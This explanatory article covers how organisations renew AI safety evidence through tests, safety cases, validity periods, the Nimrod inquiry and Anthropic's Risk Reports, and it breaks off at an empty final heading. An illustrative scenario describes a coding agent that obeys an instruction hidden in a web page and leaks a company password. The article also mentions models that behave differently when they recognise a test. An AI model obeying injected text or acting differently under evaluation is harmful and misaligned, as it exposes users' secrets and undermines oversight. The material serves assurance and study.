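# How organisations produce, check, renew and act on AI safety evidence over time

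## What a continuing evidence cycle is and why a single audit goes out of date

Safety evidence is any test result, observation, record or expert judgement that people use to support or challenge a claim about how safe an AI system is. Developers produce it before a release, and outside testers, regulators and customers produce more afterwards. Most of it describes one version of a system on one date. Developers then retrain the model, connect it to new tools and sell it to new customers, until the old results no longer describe what people are using.

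An organisation that wants to rely on safety evidence has to keep generating it, validating it, refreshing it when it goes out of date, and acting on it. These four activities form an evidence cycle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, similarly describes risk management for general-purpose AI as an iterative process that runs through development and deployment. It also finds little evidence so far on how well current practices work in the real world.

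### Tests, documents and outside checks

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find a flaw in software or will go along with a malicious request. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given threshold. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR found that nine of the twelve policies address how often the company runs its evaluations, and seven address elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability.

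Developers commonly publish a system card with a new model to report its test results and its safeguards, which are measures that lower risk, such as filters, access limits and monitoring. A developer can leave readers to draw their own conclusions from the results in a system card, but the writer of a safety case has to state a conclusion. A safety case uses evidence and step-by-step reasoning to argue that people can use a system safely enough for one particular purpose and in one particular setting.

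An audit is an independent check of an organisation's claims or conduct against stated criteria. In an external review, outsiders with access to non-public material critique the organisation's evidence and reasoning, with or without a fixed list of criteria. In March 2026, METR completed an external review of a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

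People use the word "audit" loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it more narrowly, for a review that looks mainly at a system's results, usually after deployment. In the paper's terms, "assurance" also covers how people built and run the system, and it continues through the system's life. An evidence cycle is closer to assurance in this sense, and includes audits.

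### A coding agent from January to May

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent, a language model that reads the company's code, proposes changes and tests them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). In January a test team gathers evidence for four claims. The agent fails to write a working attack on any of 40 known software flaws. It obeys none of the instructions that testers hide in 299 of the files it reads. The sandbox blocks every connection to the outside. Engineers reviewing the agent's changes catch 45 of 50 faults that the testers planted.

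The figure of 299 comes from the probability of a clean run. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 299 that chance is just under 5 per cent, so a clean run lets the testers say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one in a hundred. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for tying test results to deployment decisions, gives 29 clean trials for a limit of one in ten and 2,995 for one in a thousand. The team has to run the full number of trials again each time it repeats the test.

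A second team then validates the results by reading the transcripts, checking that the testers gave the model enough attempts and decent tools, and assessing whether the hidden instructions resemble ones an attacker would write. The head of engineering acts on the evidence by approving the agent for six months and recording which claims the approval depends on.

In March the model's provider replaces it with a successor. The January results remain true of the January model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) notes that a dated result is still evidence about the system that testers examined. But the claims about writing attacks and obeying hidden instructions have lapsed for the system now in use. Nobody has shown them to be false, but they are now what Srivastava calls "unresolved", and an unresolved claim does not count as a safe one. The sandbox claim stands, since the model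 plays no part in blocking connections. The result for the human reviewers is in between, because they have the same skills as before but the new model may make mistakes that they are worse at spotting. To refresh its evidence, the team runs the January tasks on the new model and plants a new set of faults, and all the results are within the limits.

In April the company gives the agent a tool that downloads software packages from the web. The sandbox no longer blocks everything, so the team writes and confirms a new claim that the agent can reach only approved sites. The team repeats the test with instructions hidden in files. It also repeats the attack-writing test, because downloaded software might help the agent write attacks. It does not test instructions hidden in web pages, which the agent can now read.

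In May, a page on an approved site contains a hidden instruction. The agent obeys it and posts one of the company's passwords to that site. Every claim the team tested in April is still true as worded, but the company was wrong to infer from those claims together that an agent that ignores instructions hidden in files and reaches only approved sites cannot leak a secret. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) treats this as a general hazard of AI evaluation, since two well-supported steps make a well-supported chain only if the second starts from what the first established.

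| Claim | After the March model update | After the April tool | After the May incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot write working attacks | Lapses until a rerun | Lapses until a rerun | Stands; the leak took no such skill |
| The agent ignores hidden instructions | Lapses until a rerun | Stands for files after a rerun; unknown for web pages | Stands for files; false for web pages |
| The sandbox limits outside connections | Stands | Old claim lapses; "approved sites only" replaces it | Stands, but does not keep secrets in |
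| Reviewers catch nine planted faults in ten | In doubt until a fresh sample | Stands for code changes | Stands for code changes; the leak bypassed review |

The company acts again by withdrawing the tool, changing the password, adding web pages to the test set and recording its reasons. If it later restores the tool with a filter, the filter will need its own evidence because, as Srivastava puts it, "every intervention is a new claim".

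Sorting claims this way requires knowing what each piece of evidence depends on. In Srivastava's scheme, the owner of a test result declares in advance which components it depends on (the model, prompts, tools and permissions) and whether each is critical, relevant or peripheral to it. By default, a major change to a component invalidates the result if the component is critical, requires a retest if it is relevant, and requires human review if it is peripheral. A small patch requires at most human review, even if the component is critical. This way, one update does not invalidate a whole body of evidence. However, the scheme is untested, and Srivastava concedes that it does not model the accumulation of many small patches, which could together amount to a different system.

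### How evidence ages

An audit goes out of date most obviously when the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how a year of such changes affected one audit. In September 2025, four models from four providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. Given the same 5,400 prompts in both years, it still favoured founders from elite universities, but the gap had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A preference for French over white American names, 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, had disappeared. The nine measured effects differed as a set between the two years (p = 0.005), but no individual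 difference passed the strictest test, which grouped results by founder name and corrected for the number of comparisons.

The old numbers were also an unreliable guide to the successor models. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave the founders it funded from elite universities about €30,400 more than the others. Its successor cut that difference to about €9,400 but funded elite founders far more often, so an auditor relying on the earlier finding would have looked for the bias in the size of awards rather than in who received them. However, the preference for elite universities appeared in all sixteen runs, across five providers, which suggests that a finding about a class of models can still hold after every model in it has been replaced, even if the size of the effect changes.

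Facchini studied bias in a single made-up task, so the result does not carry over directly to dangerous capabilities. Facchini also could not determine whether OpenAI had changed how it served GPT-4.1 or had replaced it with another model under the same name. Either way, the effect on customers is much the same, and they get little warning. Providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before changing or retiring a model.

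Evidence can also go out of date while the model stays the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists refreshed data, new tools and changes to scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and act) among the things that can invalidate earlier results. The way people use a model can change too. An assistant that a hospital tested for drafting letters may end up answering questions about drug doses, which those tests did not cover.

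Better elicitation undermines claims that a model cannot do something. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have. The testers have then established only that they could not get the model to do the task. Someone with a better method may succeed six months later with the same model.

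Tests also become less informative over time. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, becomes "saturated" when most models score near the top, and its scores can then no longer be used to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Test questions can also leak into the text developers use to train their models, so that a high score reflects memory more than skill. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for documenting evaluations, includes both problems among the triggers for reconsidering a test. A trigger is any event that requires someone to look at evidence again.

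Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can distort a result from the day testers obtain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly identify some tasks as evaluations and behave differently on them than in similar work for real users. This also matters as evidence ages, because a newer model may recognise a test that an older one did not. Rerunning the January tasks in March, as the software company did, gives comparable numbers only if the new model treats the tasks in the same way.

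Evidence does not go out of date at a steady rate. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* warns against marking results down by age alone, since a successor model may barely differ on one task and cross an important threshold on another. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, OpenAI reported 33.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 74.9 per cent for GPT-5, although part of that rise may come from changes in the test set-up. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) likewise says that evidence often decays in jumps. In Facchini's repeat runs over the same five weeks in autumn 2026, GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change, while the elite-university gap in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. With a fixed renewal date, GPT-4.1 would be retested sooner than necessary and Claude Fable 5.1 later than it should be.

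### People, processes and records

The people in an evidence cycle need the skill to run and criticise tests, a defined role, and in some cases the authority to stop a release. Kim and colleagues' assurance method starts with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, then interviews each of those people about whether they did it. Under Srivastava's rules, a human reviewer who cannot block or reverse an action does not count as a safeguard. Where the possible harm is severe, the person who approves a system must not be the one who evaluated it or who runs the business that profits from it. External assessors can also lack independence. Ziosi and colleagues recount that in many early "external" audits, the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope.

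Processes are the schedules, triggers and reviews that make the work happen without anyone having to decide each time to do it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw it automatically when a key assumption fails, which in effect gives the finding a validity period. They would also match the timing of checks to how each thing changes. Governance and safety culture, which change slowly, would get a deep assessment at intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated monitoring would cover what can change overnight, such as a system's settings. This design is for a mature auditing industry, which does not yet exist.

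Records have to include versions, dates, assumptions, and decisions with the reasons for them. Srivastava's register adds an owner, a review date and the events that would invalidate the evidence. Someone who revisits the evidence later may need these details. When Facchini returned to the 2025 audit a year later, the logs did not show which model had answered each request. Billing records helped confirm three of the four models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so Facchini had to rely on the program code that made the requests to identify the one model the study could re-audit.

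### Evaluation as routine work

Programme evaluators, who study whether public programmes achieve their aims, faced the problem of keeping evaluations going long before AI developers did. *The art, craft, and science of evaluation capacity building* (Compton, Baizerman and Stockdill, 2002) collects what the field knew about this problem. The editors work towards a definition of evaluation capacity building in the opening chapter, and a later chapter describes the effort at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The publisher's synopsis, on the bookseller Blackwell's site, defines the term as the often invisible work, within or between organisations, that sustains an evaluation unit and its studies. This "ongoing, everyday work" is political and administrative as well as technical, and is meant to ensure that people continue to request, carry out and use evaluations.

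Evaluation capacity concerns whether the organisation will be able to do the next study, rather than the quality of any one study. The software company's January tests were an evaluation, while its capacity consisted of the budget for repeating them in March, an engineer whose job included reading the provider's update notices, and a manager prepared to withdraw a popular tool in May.

Two general AI governance standards also include repeated checks. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary, lists monitoring after deployment among the outcomes an organisation should achieve. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems that organisations can seek certification against, requires internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals, as other ISO management standards do. Srivastava criticises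 both for setting out what an organisation should achieve and govern but leaving the organisation to work out how a given test result should lead to a decision to deploy, restrict or stop.

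## Safety cases that are updated as the system changes

An organisation can use a safety case to write down how its test results lead to a decision. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a review process in which the writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for faults in it and then passes it to the decision-maker. Either can reject the case and return it with comments.

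The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Until then, many industries had relied on fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because the rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of a system as a whole. Developers who write a safety case can choose their own methods, but reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

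A safety case also has a scope, which covers the system, its setting and the assumptions behind the argument. Buhl and colleagues include a safety margin among the assumptions in their sketch of a case for a large AI model. The margin allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for some further training of the model. Once progress exceeds the margin, the developer has to write a new case, even if its model has not changed.

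### A cyber safety case from top to bottom

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an argument that a model is not capable enough to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The paper calls this an inability argument because the argument has to hold even if the developer has no safeguards.

The case starts from the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable risk, and divides this claim by type of risk. The cyber part covers conventional and novel attacks separately. For conventional attacks, the developer describes specific routes to harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It concentrates on the routes that require the least skill, reasoning that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. Next, the developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag exercises,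 in which the model must break into a practice system. Finally, it measures how well the model does, alone or with a person's help.

| Step | Example of a claim | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The developer has covered both conventional and novel attacks |
| Route to harm | The model does not raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical national infrastructure | This is among the easiest routes to serious harm |
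| Stand-in task | The model is poor at finding software flaws in exercises | The exercises resemble real attacks |
| Test result | The model scored no higher than an apprentice | The testers brought out the model's full ability |

Goemans and colleagues write these assumptions into the case as "side-claims", which need support of their own. They also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. This layout helps a team see what a change affects. A new model version undermines the test result but not the choice of tasks. If criminals invent an easier kind of attack, the team has to re-examine the routes to harm, even though the model and its scores haven't changed.

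Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so for these the template relies on evidence that the developer monitors for them, has a written procedure for revising the case and will respond effectively. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, without an argument for why it supports the claim. This gap matters because monitoring can reveal a new kind of attack once someone has tried it, but cannot show beforehand that the model is unable to help with one. It matters most when anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

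### Indicators tied to claims

A written revision procedure works only if someone notices that the case needs revising. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, by Cârlan and colleagues (December 2024), proposes automating part of this work. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, the proposal combines "checkable safety arguments" with safety performance indicators, which link claims in the case to live measurements. A management system then helps people revise the case step by step, and Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate it on a cyber-related template.

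Safety performance indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, explain that each indicator has a threshold and belongs to a particular claim, so crossing the threshold counts as a violation of that claim. Ordinary performance measures are not tied to claims in this way. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have occurred, such as accidents. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for instance by counting how often a vehicle's software classifies something with low confidence. In the cyber case, a lagging indicator could be the number of confirmed attacks in which the model helped. A leading indicator could be the model's score on the same exercises, measured again each time testers find a better way of prompting it.

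It is less obvious how far one violation should lower confidence in a claim. Herd and Heinemann test one method on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. They express confidence as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to one. After *r* observations in favour of a claim and *s* against it, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of less than 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then raise the uncertainty because they do not know how good the test data are.

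There are so many earlier observations that adding ten missed cones in a row to the tally would lower the estimated detection rate only from 95.6 to 95.2 per cent. Herd and Heinemann therefore let confidence grow slowly while there are no violations, but shift weight from belief to disbelief as soon as one occurs. The resulting number is no longer a standard probability estimate, which they accept in order to get a faster warning.

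They ran the detector in a driving simulator, where the software has the position of every cone and can count each miss. An AI developer has no such list of the attacks its model has assisted. If an indicator of misuse stays at zero, there may have been no misuse, or the developer may have failed to detect it. Srivastava would treat a claim as unresolved if nobody monitors how it could fail, even when the indicators show no problem.

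### What software can check

Software can also work out which parts of a case a change affects. Developers traditionally did this by hand when Jaradat and Graydon wrote *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), checking whether each piece of evidence still supported its claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a program that traces an update through a safety argument for automated driving, finds the affected branch and reruns the relevant tests. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) labels each claim that still lacks evidence and estimates the effort needed to produce it. Tools can automatically regenerate evidence that is easy to produce, while people handle the complex or high-impact claims.

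Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, built a working program that checks the evidence for a tool that uses a language model to find bugs in code. The program accepts a test result only if it is recent enough and comes from the configuration now in use. When they changed the model from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, the program rejected the old model's results. If required evidence is missing, the verdict is "inconclusive", and the organisation's own policy determines whether the code is blocked or let through with a recorded exception.

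The program took at most 1.1 milliseconds to recompute one verdict after a policy change, and 1.62 seconds to recompute 1,000. Lupo and colleagues measured only this speed, not how well the underlying tool finds bugs. Their result suggests that recomputing verdicts need not cause delays. The new tests still have to be run, so a company with this software may learn almost at once that its evidence is no longer valid and then wait much longer for a replacement.

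An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. In Srivastava's scheme, the register of evidence shows that an approval needs review but leaves the decision to the person responsible. If a monitored measure crosses a threshold but no harm has occurred, the alert goes to the owner of the risk. Serious harm stops the system until someone has reviewed it. A backlog of alerts is also a reason to escalate, because a signal doesn't count as monitored until someone has reviewed it.

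### Showing that a new version is no worse

A developer that updates its model often may prefer to argue from the previous version instead of proving the whole safety case again. *A Structured Approach* sets out a template for this, called the "continuous-evolution pattern". Its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Four claims support this: the team followed a formal procedure for making and undoing changes; the new version does not perform significantly worse than the old one on safety tests; the safety performance indicators stay within limits the team set in advance; and an audit trail shows that someone checked and approved the revised case.

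The second support is weaker than it sounds, because a team can fail to find a statistically significant difference simply by running too few tests. In the same paper's case study, which uses a different pattern, an AI system replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders. On 200 made-up tenders, the reviewers' inconsistency was 2.8 per cent with the AI system and 3.0 per cent without it, and the paper concludes that the new arrangement is no worse. If these figures are shares of the 200 tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. The paper's non-inferiority test is stricter, because a team must state the largest deterioration it would accept and then show with adequate confidence that any true deterioration is smaller.

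The following illustration shows how many trials a team may need. Suppose that a model fails when it obeys a hidden instruction, and that all trials are independent. As in the software company's January tests, about 300 clean trials put the failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Detecting a rise from one version to the next takes more work. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of trials for each version is

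*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 1 to 3 per cent, the formula gives 765. A slightly more exact version gives 768, or about 770.

| What the team wants to know | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Is the new version's failure rate below 1 per cent? | 300, with no failures |
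| Has the rate risen from 1 to 3 per cent? | About 770 for each version |
| Has it risen from 1 to 2 per cent? | About 2,300 for each version |
| Has it risen from 1 to 1.17 per cent? | About 60,000 for each version |

With only 300 trials for each version, the team would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the rate from 1 to 3 per cent. Repeating the same few tests does not help much. If the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the team effectively has only 30 trials. From a clean result, it could then conclude only that the rate is below about 10 per cent.

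A team that ships monthly would need about 9,200 new trials a year for this one claim if it can reuse the old version's results. It would need twice as many if it had to rerun the old version each time because the test had changed. At ten minutes of human grading per trial, the 770 trials for each release take 128 hours, or more than three weeks of one person's time. The team will probably have to automate most of the grading or save the full comparison for major releases. It could still run the smaller 300-trial test every month, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent would fail that test more than three times in four.

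The team can also miss a gradual rise in failures if it compares each version only with the previous one. If the failure rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent in twelve equal steps, each step is about 0.17 percentage points, which the team has almost no chance of detecting with 770 trials. It should also compare new versions with a fixed baseline, such as the last version that had a full review. To do this, it must keep the baseline's detailed results and an unchanged copy of the test, because the provider may have retired the old model by then.

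### Validity periods and a complete evidence record

Srivastava's Risk-Based Evaluability Design (R-BED) adds a validity period to the declared dependencies described earlier. The team revisits a result when that period ends or a dependency changes, whichever comes first. The framework separates four activities, which the coding agent from the previous section can illustrate.

| Activity | When it happens | What it establishes | Example for the coding agent |
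|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | At the end of a validity period or approval | Whether the evidence and approval are still current | Reviewing all records before the six-month approval ends |
| Continuous monitoring | From constantly to monthly, depending on the risk | Whether a measurement has crossed its threshold | Counting attempts to connect to blocked sites |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly, depending on the risk | Whether safeguards and monitors still work | Planting faults to see if reviewers catch them |
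| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident or a near miss | Whether particular evidence still holds | Repeating the hidden-instruction test after the March model update |

Monitoring cannot replace scheduled challenges. A count of blocked connections may stay low because the agent behaves well or because the counter has broken, and the team can find out whether the counter works by attempting a forbidden connection itself. For the highest-priority risks, Srivastava suggests daily automated checks, weekly human review and monthly tests of safeguards, with approval lasting at most 90 days. These intervals are illustrative defaults and are not based on data.

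The framework also requires the team to choose an acceptable failure rate before testing. In an invented example, a customer-service agent must not be able to pay refunds above a limit, and the team will accept a failure rate of up to 10 per cent in a small trial. Testers try to force such a payment 25 times and fail each time, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7 per cent, so the claim stays unresolved. The team then adds an independent check on payments, and testers fail in all 60 attempts to get past it. This lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 6 per cent, and the claim counts as supported for that configuration.

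Below is an illustrative record for one of the coding agent's claims, as the software company might have written it after the March update.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent obeys fewer than one in 100 instructions hidden in the files it reads |
| System version | March model, system prompt 14, tools for reading, editing and testing code, no web access |
| Test | Testers hid one instruction in each of 299 files and gave the agent ordinary tasks that involved reading them |
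| Result | The agent obeyed none, so the true rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence |
| Assumptions | Outside text reaches the agent only through these files; the instructions resemble an attacker's; the trials are independent |
| Owner | Head of the test team |
| Expiry | Review by 15 June; not valid after 15 July |
| Triggers | A new model; a major change to the prompt; a tool that lets the agent read text from a new source; any hidden instruction obeyed in real use |
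| Decision | The head of engineering allows use on the company's own code until 15 July, with human review of every change |

Under Srivastava's rules, the approval must not outlast its evidence, so both end on the same day in this case. If a change requires the team to repeat a test, the old result can support existing use until a stated deadline, but it cannot support giving the agent more authority.

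Such a record might have prevented the password leak in May. Once the April tool let the agent read web pages, one of the assumptions no longer held, and the record would have gone back to its owner. But it would have helped only if someone had thought to write down that assumption in January or March, since Srivastava's software could not have supplied it.

Srivastava has not yet tested whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost, or whether the records change any of their decisions. A company could fill in all nine fields for hundreds of claims and still approve every release.

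### The Nimrod aircraft and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling in the air and ignited on a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave that the government published, traces the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. It describes the aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, as the best opportunity to find these flaws, and concludes that a careful one would have prevented the accident (executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

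The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work and left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire risk from the hot pipe, Hazard H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ, which was acting as independent adviser, also signed it off, though its staff had not read any of the reports. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* identifies the officer who signed for the ministry as a wing commander who was later promoted. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 as "Tolerable".

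The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The ministry's team had handed the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, during a period of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that none of the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft, and who might have objected, had taken part, and that very few knew the safety case existed. He called the result "paper safety". He also noted that an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases, including that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the case was any good.

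Some features of a dynamic safety case would have made this harder. A rule against approval while a serious hazard remains unresolved would have blocked the 2004 sign-off. In November of that year, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which according to the review should have been a "wake up call". Triggers in the safety case would have required someone to re-examine H73 after that incident. But no software would have corrected the "Tolerable" rating, because a program that checks an argument for consistency has to accept the judgements people enter. Srivastava makes a similar point about R-BED, whose rules "check a record, not the world".

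An elaborate display of a safety case could make people less critical of it. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams of safety arguments that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". A screen on which thousands of claims turn green after each update might have the same effect.

Feakins and colleagues accept that current AI evaluation methods are rigorous, but they see a risk of paper safety in the field's work. In their view, developers rely too heavily on tests of a finished model, which show only that the testers found no problem. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are one check among many. They want an AI safety case to begin before training, cover decisions about data and design, and continue until the developer retires the system. If they are right, repeating the final tests more often will not be enough,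 because the updated case will still lack evidence about how the developer built the model.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he still called "invaluable" in 2017. His review recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that the writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. Each aircraft type would have one short, easily understood case for its whole life, backed by a single risk register. The military would write these cases itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The review also called for an independent airworthiness authority. The Defence Secretary covered plans for a new military aviation authority in a statement to the House of Commons in December 2009, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The ministry later considered and rejected risk cases, as Feakins and colleagues note.

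The proposal to involve crews and maintainers may be the most useful one for AI developers, whatever they call the document. The engineers who run a model every day and the staff who handle misuse reports are likely to notice early when people start using it in a new way. If they had helped write the safety case, they would also know which of its assumptions the new use had broken.

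## Anthropic's recurring Risk Reports and their outside reviews

Anthropic has had a safety framework since September 2023 and has published Risk Reports since February 2026. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risk from an organisation's models and practices together, rather than from one release. Like the writer of a safety case, Anthropic has to state how large it thinks each risk is and argue for its answer. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, sets the rules for doing so. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

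### One cycle, step by step

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and practices as they stood on a coverage date at most 30 days before publication, so a description can be about seven months old before the next one replaces it. Anthropic added the coverage date in July so that the writers would not have to work in last-minute changes.

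Each Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released. It also covers a model used only by the company's staff if that model's risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports, either because it might be misaligned (act on aims its developers did not intend) or because it could automate research. The report always covers an internal model that carries out large-scale research entirely on its own.

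Specialists inside Anthropic assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and releasing models. After approving the report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose the board. They include the internal criticism so the board and the Trust can see which objections the executives overruled.

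In most cases, then, the board and the Trust learn of a decision after the executives have made it. Both must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers would impose much of the risk anyway. The chief executive could not sign under Srivastava's rule that nobody who runs the business should approve a system that could do severe harm.

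In each report, Anthropic must also look back at the previous one and say where its safeguards changed or fell short of what it had said, whether its decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable, and which of its public goals it missed. This makes it harder for Anthropic to describe a safeguard in one report and quietly drop it before the next.

Under the policy, some events trigger an analysis of a single model before the next report. In April 2026, Anthropic published a separate risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, rating the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also admitted errors in its processes and conceded that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

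| Event | What the policy requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cycle | A new Risk Report | Three to six months after the last |
| Public release of a significantly more capable model | A published analysis of that model | At release |
| Discovery that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | A published analysis of that model | 30 days |
| Staff reports of possible breaches | An update to the board | Every quarter |
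| A confirmed breach with a material safety risk | Notice to the board | Promptly |
| Routine check of procedures | A review by an outside organisation | About once a year |

Each year, an outside organisation checks only whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. It does not check whether Anthropic's conclusions were right, so a poor assessment could pass if it arrived on time with the correct approvals.

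### Who can see and challenge the evidence

The public receives a redacted text, and Anthropic marks each redaction and tries to give a brief reason for it. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive one with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, the policy was to give the full text to everyone with ordinary clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the evidence was too sensitive to share so widely. The policy relies on employees who have read the full text to object if the public version leaves out something important, and fewer employees are now in a position to do so.

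Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or by name. Reports can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a member of the board. Anthropic must investigate, record its findings and protect the person from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) posted new rules on its policy page that also allow staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal channel may be more useful, because staff who notice an odd setting or a missing log will often be unsure whether it breaks a rule.

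Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only when two conditions hold. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and its public version must be so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions go this far. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, but the result may stay private.

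In a full review, at least one outside organisation receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic may redact only what it must for legal reasons, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and may criticise how Anthropic behaved during the review as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of work.

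### How missed deadlines and competition shaped the policy

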